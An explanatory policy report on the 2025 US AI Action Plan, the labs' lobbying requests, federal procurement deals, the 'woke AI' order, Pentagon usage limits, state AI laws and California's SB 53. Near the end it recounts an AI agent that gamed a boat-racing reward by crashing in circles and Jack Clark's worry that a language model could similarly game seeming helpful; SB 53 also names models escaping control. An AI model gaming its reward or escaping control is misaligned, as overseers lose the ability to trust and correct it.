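|---|---|---|---|---|
| Override state AI laws | OpenAI, Google, Meta | Less federal funding for states with burdensome AI rules; no preemption | Partly met | Against heavy regulation in general |
| Protect AI training as fair use | OpenAI, Google, Meta | Nothing | Passed over | No clear position |
| Build 50 gigawatts for AI by 2027 | Anthropic | No target | Passed over | Wanted more power but had no such target |
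| Speed up permits for data centers and power | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | Exemptions from some environmental reviews; federal land for data centers | Met | The same |
| Provide public finance for data centers | OpenAI | Nothing | Passed over | In favor, according to OpenAI |
| Buy more AI, and faster | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | AI tools for all federal employees who could benefit; a shared purchasing system; nothing on FedRAMP | Partly met | The same general aim |
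| Avoid special purchasing rules for AI | Google | A new rule against "top-down ideological bias" in models | Rejected | The opposite |
| Test frontier models for security risks | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google | Tests by CAISI in partnership with the labs | Met | Unclear |
| Leave open models unrestricted | Meta | Federal encouragement; developers decide what to release | Met | Interested in open-source development |
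| Get labs to disclose more | Anthropic | Nothing | Passed over | Against new burdens on companies |
| Collect better data on AI and jobs | Anthropic | Studies by the federal statistical agencies | Met | A general promise to favor workers |

The labs had four requests met, two partly met and five not met, but these totals depend on how one divides the requests. A different choice of rows could easily make the labs look more or less successful. Two of the results also need explanation.

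On state laws, the White House told agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding discretionary funding, and told the Federal Communications Commission to examine whether state rules got in the way of its work. It also wrote that Washington should not interfere with states' rights to pass "prudent laws". This was much less than the companies wanted, though OpenAI had acknowledged in a footnote that only Congress could grant the request in full.

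On jobs, Anthropic suggested adding questions about AI to two Census Bureau surveys. The White House accepted the general idea but chose a different Census survey and proposed to rely on data that agencies already collected.

The plan also contained measures that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not requested. The White House told the Federal Trade Commission to review investigations and settlements from earlier years and drop anything that unduly burdened AI innovation, which could be valuable to the industry. It told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent body, to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guide to managing AI risks. It wanted the Defense Department to secure priority access to commercial computing power during a national emergency. It also wanted all institutions with federal research funding to buy synthetic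 DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders and customers. This is among the plan's firmest safety rules, but it applies to biology labs rather than AI labs.

### Why a match does not prove influence

In its published response, Anthropic wrote that many of the plan's recommendations "reflect" its submission. The two documents may resemble each other, but that is weak evidence that Anthropic changed anyone's mind.

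Trump and Vance had announced much of the administration's program before the companies replied, and OSTP's request for comments listed topics that later appeared in the plan. The administration had already expressed interest in data centers before the companies wrote in favor of them, so the letters may have had little influence on the plan's promotion of data centers.

The administration also influenced the labs, which adapted their proposals to the people reading them. OpenAI opened its submission by quoting Trump's order, and Google borrowed Vance's phrase about catching "lightning in a bottle". Platformer observed that OpenAI and Meta used DeepSeek's success to argue for policies they had sought before DeepSeek became well known.

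Suppose the plan had a 95 percent chance of including faster permits without any lobbying and a 99 percent chance with it. Their inclusion would then be almost no evidence that the lobbying worked. If another request had a 30 percent chance without lobbying and a 60 percent chance with it, its inclusion should double our odds that the lobbying worked. These numbers are invented, but they show why the rows that deserve attention are those where the administration had no settled view or had leaned the other way.

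By this standard, open models are a poor test of the labs' influence. Meta got most of what it wanted, and Anthropic's proposal to restrict exports of some model weights was not adopted. But *National AI Action plan should expand open-source offerings, respondents say* (Washington Technology, 2025) reports that many companies and research bodies supported open-source AI. Stanford HAI (2025), a university AI institute, put open innovation first among its recommendations. The White House could therefore have reached the same position without Meta's input.

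The rule on ideological bias is more informative because it went against a lab's stated wishes. Google had warned against purchasing requirements that apply only to AI, but the White House recommended that agencies buy only from language model developers who keep their systems "objective and free from top-down ideological bias". Trump had called for unbiased AI in January, and here he put that goal ahead of the industry's convenience.

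The White House left public finance out of the plan in July, which also counts against the idea that the labs dictated it. Public finance was probably the most valuable thing OpenAI wanted, and the company claimed the administration already supported it. The omission came well before the November dispute made federal guarantees politically embarrassing. However, an omission is weaker evidence than a refusal, and officials may have regarded taxes and loans as matters for Congress.

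Comparing documents can't reveal private meetings or phone calls. Any copying might also be uncredited, because OpenAI and Google both allowed the government to reuse their text without attribution.

### Copyright

The largest request that the plan did not address concerned copyright. AI companies train their models on huge amounts of text, images and other material, much of it copyrighted. They argue that this is fair use, which allows some uses of protected works without permission. Many writers, artists and publishers disagree, and several had already sued, including the New York Times, which was suing OpenAI and Microsoft.

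The companies wanted different kinds of help on copyright. Google defended fair use and legal exceptions for text and data mining, which would avoid long negotiations with copyright owners. OpenAI wanted officials to monitor lawsuits and intervene where "pro-innovation principles are at risk". Meta wanted Trump to settle the issue by executive order, though a president can't tell the courts how to interpret copyright law.

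OpenAI made the most dramatic argument, claiming that if Chinese developers could use everything and American companies lost fair use, "the race for AI is effectively over". Access to data does matter, and Chinese companies may well ignore American copyrights, but OpenAI's conclusion leaves out the possibility of paying for licenses. More than 400 actors and other Hollywood figures argued in their own submission that AI companies could negotiate licenses as other industries do. Platformer argued that it was absurd to suggest America would immediately lose to China if the labs had to license their data. A better argument for OpenAI's position is that licensing millions of works from millions of owners would be slow and expensive, perhaps too expensive for small companies.

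The White House mentioned neither copyright nor fair use in the plan, an omission that Georgetown Law called a "surprising snub" to the industry. But at the launch event, Trump called for a single federal standard on AI companies' use of copyrighted works and took the industry's side, while admitting that advisers had told him this would be unpopular. Officials then told Politico that the courts should decide, according to Publishers Weekly's *Trump's AI Action Plan Would Nuke Copyright Law* (2025), whose headline fits Trump's remarks much better than the plan.

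The companies kept making requests after the plan came out. The plan's first action was to seek comments on federal regulations that hold back AI, which OSTP (2025) did in September. In reply, the Chamber of Progress, an advocacy group backed by technology companies, urged Trump to order the Justice and Commerce departments to support AI companies in copyright cases, according to Bloomberg Law's *Big Tech Group Urges Trump to Intervene in AI Copyright Suits* (2025).

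Around the start of September 2026, the administration told a federal judge that a "narrow" view of fair use would undermine national security, and it dismissed a conflicting report by the US Copyright Office as "threadbare", according to Whitford (2026), in *Trump administration escalates AI training defense with US court statement*. It had not addressed a court directly on AI training and fair use before. OpenAI had proposed this kind of intervention almost 18 months earlier, using the same national security argument.

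So "passed over" describes the plan accurately but not the final outcome. The delay may mean that the labs gradually persuaded a reluctant administration, or that the administration agreed with them all along and was waiting for a suitable case. Trump's remarks in July 2025 make the second explanation more likely, at least for his own view.

### Model testing

The best evidence in the plan that the labs may have made a difference is that federal model testing survived. In March 2025, Platformer reported that the AI Safety Institute was "currently being gutted".

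Anthropic, OpenAI and Google wanted nearly the same thing from the government in its work with AI companies. Anthropic wanted the administration to preserve the AI Safety Institute and build on the testing agreements the institute had signed with AI companies. OpenAI suggested "reimagining" the institute as a single point of contact between the labs and the government. Google wanted NIST to lead voluntary testing.

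The administration kept the institute, now renamed CAISI, and gave it a role in more than a dozen of the plan's actions. CAISI would test frontier models for risks involving cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It would also look for security flaws in foreign models and check whether Chinese models repeated Communist Party talking points.

Some of this is close to OpenAI's wording. OpenAI had proposed testing foreign models for "back doors or malign influence", and the White House wrote of "malign foreign influence" and "the possibility of backdoors". Both phrases are common in writing about national security, so the similarity is weak evidence at most that the White House drew on OpenAI's proposal.

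The labs disagreed about whether testing should be mandatory. Anthropic thought the law should eventually require developers to test their models if evidence showed critical national security risks. OpenAI wanted participation to stay "purely voluntary", with rewards for companies that took part. The White House proposed testing "in partnership with frontier AI developers" without requiring it, which is much closer to OpenAI's position.

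The labs also had good commercial reasons to want a federal tester. The government knows things about weapons that private companies can't easily learn. Google hoped that foreign governments would accept the results of American tests, so that a company could test a model once and sell it everywhere. The labs' agreement on testing therefore doesn't show that they shared a concern about safety.

The labs were not alone in supporting the institute. A broad coalition had lobbied Congress for it, and a think tank told OSTP to preserve but refocus it, according to TechTarget. The administration might also have kept the testers for its own reasons, since officials worried about Chinese AI need people who can examine it. Still, this request succeeded even though the administration's public statements pointed the other way, which was not true of the request for faster permits.

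### Anthropic's verdict

Anthropic responded warmly on the day the plan came out. It praised the faster permits, the wider use of AI in government, the retraining programs for workers and the commitment to CAISI. It especially commended the plan's support for research into interpretability (how models work internally) and into methods of controlling AI systems. Anthropic had not asked for either in March, so its praise extended to parts of the plan it had no visible role in shaping.

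Anthropic somewhat overstated how much the AI Action Plan reflected its ideas. It said the plan would have the White House budget office tackle "resource constraints, procurement limitations, and programmatic obstacles" to federal AI adoption, and counted this among the proposals closely aligned with its recommendations. The quoted words come from Anthropic's own submission. The plan has no such instruction, although it gives the budget office several related jobs.

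Anthropic's main regret was about transparency. It wanted the leading developers to publish reports on their safety tests and their models' capabilities, and to meet basic standards for managing catastrophic risks that outsiders could verify. It argued that such rules need not hold back innovation, since OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic already had voluntary safety frameworks. In its March submission, it had only urged the administration to find ways to encourage disclosure.

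The administration's best reply is that a young industry changes quickly, so a reporting rule written in 2025 could soon require the wrong information while costing small companies the most. The White House had warned against smothering AI in bureaucracy "at this early stage". Anthropic could answer that its proposal covered only the leading developers, and that a company can weaken a voluntary framework when a competitor gets ahead.

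Like the administration, Anthropic preferred a single national transparency standard to a patchwork of state laws. But it would not support barring states from acting if the federal government did nothing, and it objected to the administration's decision to let Nvidia sell its H20 chip to China.

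## What did the government buy from the labs in 2025, and on what terms?

The labs were signing agreements to sell to the government while the White House was still writing its AI Action Plan. The announcements mentioned hundreds of millions of dollars, but the government committed very little money, and some agencies paid less than a dollar.

### OpenAI for Government

On June 16, 2025, OpenAI put all its public-sector work under one name, OpenAI for Government. The initiative absorbed ChatGPT Gov (a version of the chatbot for agencies) and the company's existing projects with the national laboratories, the Air Force Research Laboratory, NASA, the National Institutes of Health and the Treasury, according to OpenAI (2025). It offered federal, state and local governments the company's most capable models on secure systems, hands-on support, early information about new products and, on a limited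 basis, custom models for national security.

To show that the product worked, OpenAI cited a Pennsylvania pilot in which ChatGPT saved state employees about 105 minutes a day on routine tasks. The example is probably favorable, since OpenAI chose it for a sales announcement.

The first new customer was the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which promotes the use of AI across the military. The two sides described their agreement differently. OpenAI wrote about health care for service members and their families, data on military purchasing, and cyber defense. The Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025) mentions "warfighting and enterprise domains". DefenseScoop's *Pentagon tapping OpenAI, other vendors for ‘frontier AI’ projects* reports that an unnamed CDAO official said the work would help increase the military's "lethality". The article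 also notes that the office's earlier list of warfighting uses for AI included intelligence, operational planning, and weapons development and testing.

Both descriptions may have been honest, because the two sides had not yet decided what to build. An OpenAI spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the applications were "yet to be determined".

### The Pentagon awards

On July 14, CDAO (2025) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a $200 million ceiling. OpenAI's award was its June agreement, announced again. The Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025) lists only the three new awards, to Anthropic, Google and AIQ Phase LLC, a San Francisco company that is evidently xAI under another name. Meta was the only one of the five frontier labs without an award. CDAO wanted the companies to develop "agentic" workflows, in which an AI system carries out a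 multi-step task with little supervision.

All four awards were "other transaction" agreements. An ordinary federal contract must follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation, a long rulebook on how agencies choose suppliers, set prices and check costs. An other transaction agreement is also legally binding, but it lets the Pentagon pay for research and prototypes without following all of those rules, as Calibre Defence's *Defence AI* (2025) explains. This makes it faster, and more attractive to companies that have never set up their accounting for military contracts.

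The agreement also has a second stage, in which the Pentagon can give the same company a production contract without a new competition if the prototype succeeds. For example, the Pentagon's contract list for June 16 includes a contract worth up to $96 million for Booz Allen Hamilton to install and maintain wireless networks for the Navy's civilian mariners. Booz Allen received it without competing bids because it followed from a prototype agreement. OpenAI's spokesperson said its project was "structured to lead into a potential follow-on production agreement".

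The Pentagon initially committed $1,999,998 to each of the four labs, or 1 percent of each award's $200 million ceiling. The awards could total $800 million, but the initial commitments came to just under $8 million. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $10 billion, so its full ceiling equaled 2 percent of a year's revenue, as Breaking Defense's *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* calculated. The money initially committed to OpenAI equaled 0.02 percent.

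This award so far looks less solid than Breaking Defense expected. Large Pentagon technology contracts often pay out only a small part of their huge ceilings, but Breaking Defense thought this one would be firmer than most and noted that the work was due to finish in about a year. HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, a contract database's entry for the OpenAI agreement, shows that by the end of March 2026 the end date had moved to June 2027, the listed potential value had risen by one dollar, and the Pentagon had still committed only about $2 million.

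The Pentagon could have bought more from OpenAI through other agreements or resellers, so the entry doesn't show everything it spent. In October 2025, for instance, U.S. Cyber Command signed a one-year, $3.5 million agreement with OpenAI for training on an AI platform, according to HigherGov's *HB00012690001*. Hardly anyone noticed this agreement, although the full amount was committed at once and was more than the amount committed under the better-known one.

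The labs had reasons besides immediate revenue to want the awards. Anthropic said it expected to build prototypes "fine-tuned on DOD data" and to receive feedback from people using them. Fine-tuning would mean training its models further on military data that no private customer could supply. Google wanted the military to use its AI chips and cloud services as well as its models, according to *Google Public Sector awarded $200 million contract* (Kelly, 2025). xAI used the day of its award to launch a line of products called Grok for Government, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI announces $200 million contract with Pentagon*.

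The larger attraction was probably the rest of the federal market. The government spends about $140 billion a year on technology, according to Fortune (2026). If AI companies captured 1 percent of that, they would earn $1.4 billion a year, or seven times the ceiling of one Pentagon award. Selling to the military may also reassure banks and hospitals that a product is secure.

CDAO had something to gain too. Several of its senior posts were empty, and there were rumors that the Pentagon might cut it or merge it with another office. Breaking Defense wrote that managing a major contract would help CDAO survive.

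A $2 million commitment gives a customer little influence over a company with $10 billion in revenue, so any power the Pentagon had to direct the labs must have come from something else. The prospect of later contracts is a more likely source, though the labs could earn much more from selling to businesses.

### ChatGPT for a dollar

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for the rest of the government, got the labs' products for almost nothing. Its OneGov program is meant to replace many separate agency purchases with one government-wide deal for each supplier. GSA (2025) announced an offer from OpenAI on August 6. It added Anthropic six days later, Google on August 21, and xAI in September. Meta also took part, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s Grok AI Cleared for Use Across US Government Agencies* (2025).

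| Product | Announced | Price per agency | Original term |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Enterprise | August 6, 2025 | $1 | One year |
| Claude for Enterprise and Claude for Government | August 12, 2025 | $1 | Up to one year |
| Gemini for Government | August 21, 2025 | $0.47 | Through 2026 |
| Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast | September 25, 2025 | $0.42 | 18 months, to March 2027 |

Each of these prices covered a whole agency. ChatGPT Enterprise had previously cost the government $191 per user a year, according to a GSA spokesperson cited in the Washington Examiner's *GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT*. An agency with 1,000 users therefore paid $1 instead of $191,000.

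GSA (2026) estimated that its AI agreements saved about $1.4 billion and gave roughly 3.5 million federal employees access. That comes to $400 per employee, about twice the old annual price of ChatGPT. The estimate probably compares the promotional prices with what several products would otherwise have cost. But an agency that got 1,000 subscriptions for a dollar saved $191,000 only if it would otherwise have bought them at the old price.

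On August 15, 2025, Ask Sage, a company that helps organizations use various AI models, filed a protest with the Government Accountability Office over GSA's $1-a-year agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Ask Sage's chief executive, Nicolas Chaillan, a former Air Force software chief, argued that the deals avoided proper competition and would tie agencies to their suppliers, since nobody knew the price after the first year (Washington Technology, *Protest hits GSA’s $1-a-year agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2025). The company also claimed that some of the services had not passed the FedRAMP security review (Bell, *GSA’s $1 or Less AI Deals*, 2025).

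Chaillan had a commercial interest in the outcome. Ask Sage already supplied the Army's system for using language models, and it is hard to compete with a product that costs a dollar. The security complaint also applies much more to some products than to others. Anthropic's government version supported work at FedRAMP's High level and Google's cloud products had High authorization, but GSA described FedRAMP-aligned versions of Grok as an upgrade.

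Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law expert at George Washington University, made the argument about dependence more carefully. She thought agencies were unlikely to be technically locked in to one product, but that habit could have much the same effect. Employees build their work around a tool, and the agency then has to pay for it or disrupt the work. Tillipman said she would weep if she had to destroy her own Claude account, according to FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026). Federal purchasing rules already warn about suppliers that bid below cost to win business.

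GSA seems to have recognized the danger early. In September 2025 its officials said they were trying to lengthen the short-term deals to stop suppliers from gradually becoming part of agencies' infrastructure, MeriTalk reported. An agency whose staff can use ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok also has a better chance of getting a fair price than one that has used only one of them.

OpenAI's promotional offer expired in September 2026. Its replacement lasts 27 months and waives the license fee, normally $15 per user a month. Agencies pay half the commercial price for what they use, with no minimum spend, according to OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026). An agency whose ChatGPT use would cost $100,000 at commercial rates will therefore pay $50,000, compared with $1 the year before.

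This is a better result than Tillipman feared, because GSA kept a large discount and agencies can leave. It is also roughly what one would expect from a company that had used a cheap trial to find customers. Because the price is based on usage, the agencies that rely on the product most will pay the most. The deal will face a harder test when the discount ends in December 2028.

It is unclear how strong the habit of using AI tools has become. In May 2026, a GSA official said that agencies had placed more than 120 orders, giving about 3.4 million people access to the tools. Many people with access to workplace software never open it, so this figure doesn't support FedScoop's statement that millions of employees "have been using" the tools. OpenAI counted more than a million users, including those in state and local government.

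These deals look like a trade between the two sides. The administration wanted agencies to adopt AI quickly and cheaply, and the labs wanted to become government suppliers. Only the future cost to taxpayers might count as corporate capture, and that cost depends on how well GSA negotiates with suppliers its employees have come to like.

### The order against "woke AI"

On July 23, the day the AI Action Plan came out, Trump turned its recommendation on ideological bias into an instruction to agencies by signing Executive Order 14319. The full text, the Federal Register's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), sets two conditions for any language model an agency buys:

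- *Truth-seeking*: the model must answer factual questions truthfully, put historical accuracy, science and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty.
- *Ideological neutrality*: the model must be a nonpartisan tool, and its developer must not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgments into its answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

One of Trump's three examples of the problem was a model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers in pictures. This was evidently Google's Gemini, which had embarrassed the company in early 2024. The order's own definition of neutrality was somewhat one-sided, since it called diversity, equity and inclusion an ideological dogma and listed unconscious bias and systemic racism among the suspect concepts.

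The order covers only what the government buys. Trump wrote that the federal government should hesitate to regulate how models work in the private market. But a lab may not want to maintain separate models for the government and everyone else, so a purchasing rule can affect ordinary customers too. Axios (2025) warned that companies would have to weigh their decisions about content against "the whims of the Trump administration".

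The order also gave vendors a fairly easy way to comply. Agencies could accept disclosure of a model's system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives it), its specifications or its test results, and were to avoid demanding model weights. If a vendor broke the terms and failed to fix the problem, the agency could end the contract and charge the vendor for removing the model.

The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) had 120 days to write detailed guidance and took three weeks longer. In OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), issued on December 11, the budget office repeated the neutrality principle almost word for word but left out the phrase "such as DEI". It told agencies to request at least four things from anyone selling them a language model:

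- an acceptable use policy, which is OMB's term for a usage policy;
- a model, system or data card, meaning a document that summarizes how the developer trained and tested the model and what risks it found;
- tutorials or guides for users;
- a way for users to complain about answers that violate the two principles.

For more sensitive uses, an agency can also request information such as the results of political bias tests, the system prompt and any changes the developer made to satisfy a foreign government's rules. Agencies had until March 11, 2026, to update their purchasing policies. OMB exempted national security systems but encouraged agencies to apply the guidance to them where practicable. The guidance expires after two years unless OMB renews it.

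Most of the labs had little to change, because they already published usage policies, user guides and some form of model card, and the complaint channel can be an email inbox. The contracts changed more, since agencies had to make compliance a condition of payment. Although the order began as an attack on woke chatbots, it ended up mostly requiring documentation, which is rather useful. Anthropic thus got some of the disclosure it had found lacking in the AI Action Plan, although vendors have to give the documents only to the agency.

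Hickok (2026) argued in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* that the guidance was too weak. Vendors test their own models and decide how much detail to put in their documents. Agencies need to change existing contracts only where practicable, so the near-free offers could continue as before. Her main example was Grok. A coalition that included her organization, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, told OMB that Grok had promoted claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa and cast doubt on the Holocaust death toll. Kratsios had told senators that the consequences for selling the government an inaccurate model were "pretty harsh", but by March 2026 the administration had imposed no such consequences on xAI and was expanding its use of Grok.

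Hickok's criticism of the feedback process is weaker. She wrote that complaints would most often reach only the vendor, but OMB also told agencies to create their own process for employees to report biased answers. Her point about Grok is harder to answer, because xAI was the natural place to start if the government had wanted to enforce neutrality strictly.

GSA later began writing the principles into its own contracts. It issued a draft clause in March 2026, which also covered the terms behind that year's dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026). *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia objected to parts of a revised version, including the "unbiased AI principles." GSA made some changes and put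 the clause into effect on October 19, 2026, according to *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026).

The government did steer the labs with this order, but only modestly. They kept selling to the government under rules that Google had opposed, though the administration had asked little of them.

### The Genesis Mission

Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order on November 24, 2025. He told the Energy Department to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data into a single platform, where researchers could train AI models for science and use AI agents to run experiments. In December the department announced collaboration agreements with 24 organizations. These included Microsoft, Nvidia and other suppliers of chips and cloud computing, as well as four of the five frontier labs, with Meta again the exception.

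The agreements to collaborate were not purchases, and they built on earlier work. OpenAI already had models at the Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia laboratories. In July, Anthropic had announced that Livermore would offer Claude to more than 10,000 scientists and other staff.

The Genesis Mission gave the national laboratories and the AI labs things that each could not easily have built or found elsewhere. The national laboratories have decades of experimental data, much of it unavailable to the public, and scientists who can tell whether a model's answer is right. The AI labs have the best general-purpose models. Genesis is therefore a better example of a two-sided bargain than the cheap chatbots, which the government could get from several interchangeable suppliers.

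### Weapons and surveillance

The labs' own rules limited what the government could do with their products. *OpenAI lands $200 million Pentagon contract to develop AI for national security* (Kundu, 2025) reports that OpenAI dropped its ban on "military and warfare" uses in early 2024 but kept a ban on developing or using weapons. When it signed with the Pentagon in June 2025, the company said every use would have to comply with its policies, including the weapons ban.

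In February 2025, Google removed from its AI principles a promise not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. It replaced that promise with a general commitment to human oversight, international law and human rights.

Anthropic kept the most detailed restrictions. Since 2024 it had made exceptions to let selected agencies use Claude for legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis, but these did not cover weapons design or use, censorship, or malicious cyber operations. Its general policy also restricted surveillance and some kinds of police work. Anthropic presented these limits as a selling point, writing in its July 2025 announcement that "strict usage policies" helped make Claude "uniquely suited for sensitive national security applications".

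A ban on weapons work can be difficult to apply. If an analyst uses a model to find enemy radar stations in satellite photographs, and an officer later uses the list to choose targets, the model has helped someone use a weapon without designing or firing one. Planning supply routes for an invasion is less directly connected to weapons but still plainly part of a war. OpenAI could therefore forbid weapons work and take money for "warfighting" without an outright contradiction, provided that it and the government agreed on what counted as weapons work.

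Neither the Pentagon nor the labs announced who would decide whether a particular military use broke a lab's rules. In 2025 the Pentagon had little reason to press the labs on this, since it had ordered only prototypes and two of its four suppliers, OpenAI and Anthropic, had publicly said that their usage policies mattered to the work. In 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon fought over who would decide.

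## Why did state AI laws set Anthropic against the White House?

Anthropic's quarrel with the Trump administration began over state law, before its dispute with the Pentagon. In March 2025, OpenAI, Google and Meta asked the White House to override state AI rules, but Anthropic did not. Later that year, Anthropic opposed a federal ban on enforcing those rules and endorsed a new California law. David Sacks, the administration's AI czar, accused the company of spreading fear to get regulations that hurt startups.

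### The ten-year moratorium

House Republicans put the moratorium on state AI laws into the 2025 budget bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. Budget bills of this kind need only a simple majority in the Senate, so Republicans could hope to pass it without Democratic votes. States could still have written AI laws, but they could not have enforced them for ten years. According to Tene's *Federal AI Moratorium Dies on the Vine*, more than 1,000 AI bills were moving through state legislatures at the time, and the moratorium would have halted them.

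Sacks and Michael Kratsios of OSTP supported the moratorium. It was also the top priority for Microsoft, Meta and other large technology companies, according to Bloomberg's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025).

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly opposed the moratorium and proposed a national standard instead. Later that year, he said his objection was that the moratorium "would have blocked any action without offering a federal alternative".

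Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Commerce Committee, tried to save the moratorium by agreeing on a shorter version with Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican. That compromise collapsed, as Hendrix (2025) reported in *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote*. Blackburn and Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, then proposed removing the moratorium. The Senate agreed 99 to 1 early on July 1, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*.

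The margin overstates the opposition. Only one senator voted to keep the provision, so nearly everyone who would have accepted a shorter moratorium must have voted to remove this one. Republicans also cared more about the rest of the budget bill. The bill passed the Senate 51–50 on Vice President Vance's tie-breaking vote, Inside Privacy notes. With no votes to spare, party leaders had little reason to fight over AI. Trump signed the bill without the moratorium on July 4.

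Still, the president's technology advisers and some of the world's richest companies had failed to get the moratorium from a Republican Senate. Anthropic can't take much of the credit, because many other organizations had opposed it too.

### What the labs disagreed about

| Lab | Position on state AI laws | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Federal law should override state rules on frontier model security, and labs should cooperate with federal testers voluntarily | Asked for preemption in March 2025 |
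| Google | Federal law should override state laws on frontier models | Asked for preemption in March 2025 |
| Meta | In favor of preemption | Made the moratorium a top priority |
| xAI | Against Colorado's AI law | Sued Colorado |
| Anthropic | One national standard would be best, but states should be free to act until Congress does | Opposed the moratorium and endorsed California's SB 53 |

Anthropic agreed with OpenAI, Google and Meta that one national rule would be better than fifty state rules, but it disagreed with them about what should happen until Congress wrote one.

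Whether Congress or the states act first changes the labs' incentives. If Congress had blocked state laws first, the labs would have had ten years without state rules and little reason to help write a federal law. Labs that already face several sets of state rules have a strong reason to ask Congress for a single one.

The administration's best answer is that one large state can regulate the whole country while Congress is still debating. Sriram Krishnan, the White House AI advisor, accused safety groups of exploiting their influence in California to set AI rules nationwide, according to *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025). Most of the leading labs are based in California. A lab that writes a safety plan to satisfy California will probably use it everywhere, so Krishnan was right that voters in other states would live under a rule they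 had no part in making, though whether that is bad depends on the rule.

### California's SB 53

California's legislature passed a bill to regulate frontier models, SB 1047, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Amodei told KQED that Anthropic had "mixed feelings" about the bill because its precise tests would have been too rigid for such a fast-moving field. After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics and industry experts for advice, and State Senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 53 to carry out their recommendations.

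SB 53 is mostly a disclosure law. A large developer has to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report serious safety incidents to the state. The law doesn't require a company to get permission before releasing a model or set a level of safety the model must reach. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The harm would have to come from a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

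The enacted text, AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), uses two thresholds to determine who has which obligations. One is 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training, the same number President Biden used in the order Trump revoked. The other is $500 million in annual revenue, including affiliates.

| Company | Main duties under SB 53 |
|---|---|
| One that has not used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model | None |
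| One that has, with revenue of $500 million or less | Publish basic facts about each new model, such as its release date, languages and intended uses; report critical safety incidents; make no false statements about catastrophic risk; protect whistleblowers |
| One that has, with revenue above $500 million | All of the above; publish and follow a safety framework; summarize its risk assessments for each new model; send the state summaries of risks from models it uses internally |

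Companies normally have 15 days to report an incident, but only 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Only the state attorney general can sue, for at most $1 million per violation. Anthropic would take in $1 million in about 75 minutes at the annual revenue rate of $7 billion it had reached by October 2025.

Legislators weakened the bill to address opponents' concerns. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a September 11 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists the changes. Legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, reduced the original $10 million maximum penalty, and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. They also raised the original $100 million revenue threshold, which spared medium-sized companies the heavier duties.

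Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 on September 8, three days after the last of these amendments. It wrote that the bill would "formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow", and that without such a law competition might push labs to cut back on safety and disclosure. It also warned that the bill's computing threshold could miss some powerful models, and wanted the law to make developers describe their tests in more detail and let regulators update the rules.

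Nolan reported that no other major lab backed the bill. The Senate passed the final version 29–8 on September 13, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), and Newsom signed it on September 29.

The law defers to the federal government in several places. It does not apply where federal law preempts it, and companies can meet its incident-reporting duty by following a federal standard that the state has judged at least as strict. It also overrides any rules that California's cities and counties have made since the start of 2025 about how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, much as the labs wanted Congress to override California's rules.

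### The exchange of October 2025

The public fight started with an essay that does not mention state laws. On October 13, 2025, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, published *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, a speech he had given at a conference in Berkeley, in *Import AI 431* (Clark, 2025). He compared humanity to a child who sees frightening shapes in a dark bedroom, then turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes on a chair. With AI, Clark wrote, we turn on the light and find "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine".

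Clark said he was optimistic about how far the technology would go and also "deeply afraid", for several reasons. In 2016 he and Amodei, then both at OpenAI, had written about an AI system that learned to play a boat-racing game by driving in circles, crashing and catching fire, because this scored more points than finishing the race. He thought a language model trained to seem helpful could go wrong in the same way. Anthropic's newest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, showed more signs of awareness of its own situation than earlier models. AI tools were also starting to write parts of the software that would train their successors.

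Clark's policy proposals were milder than his metaphors. He wanted labs to listen to unions, religious leaders and other people outside the industry. He urged the public to force companies to share data about AI's effects on jobs, monitor its effects on mental health and children, and publish details about models that don't do what their developers intend. A suspicious reader could still object to his observation that a public crisis "gives policymakers air cover for more ambitious things".

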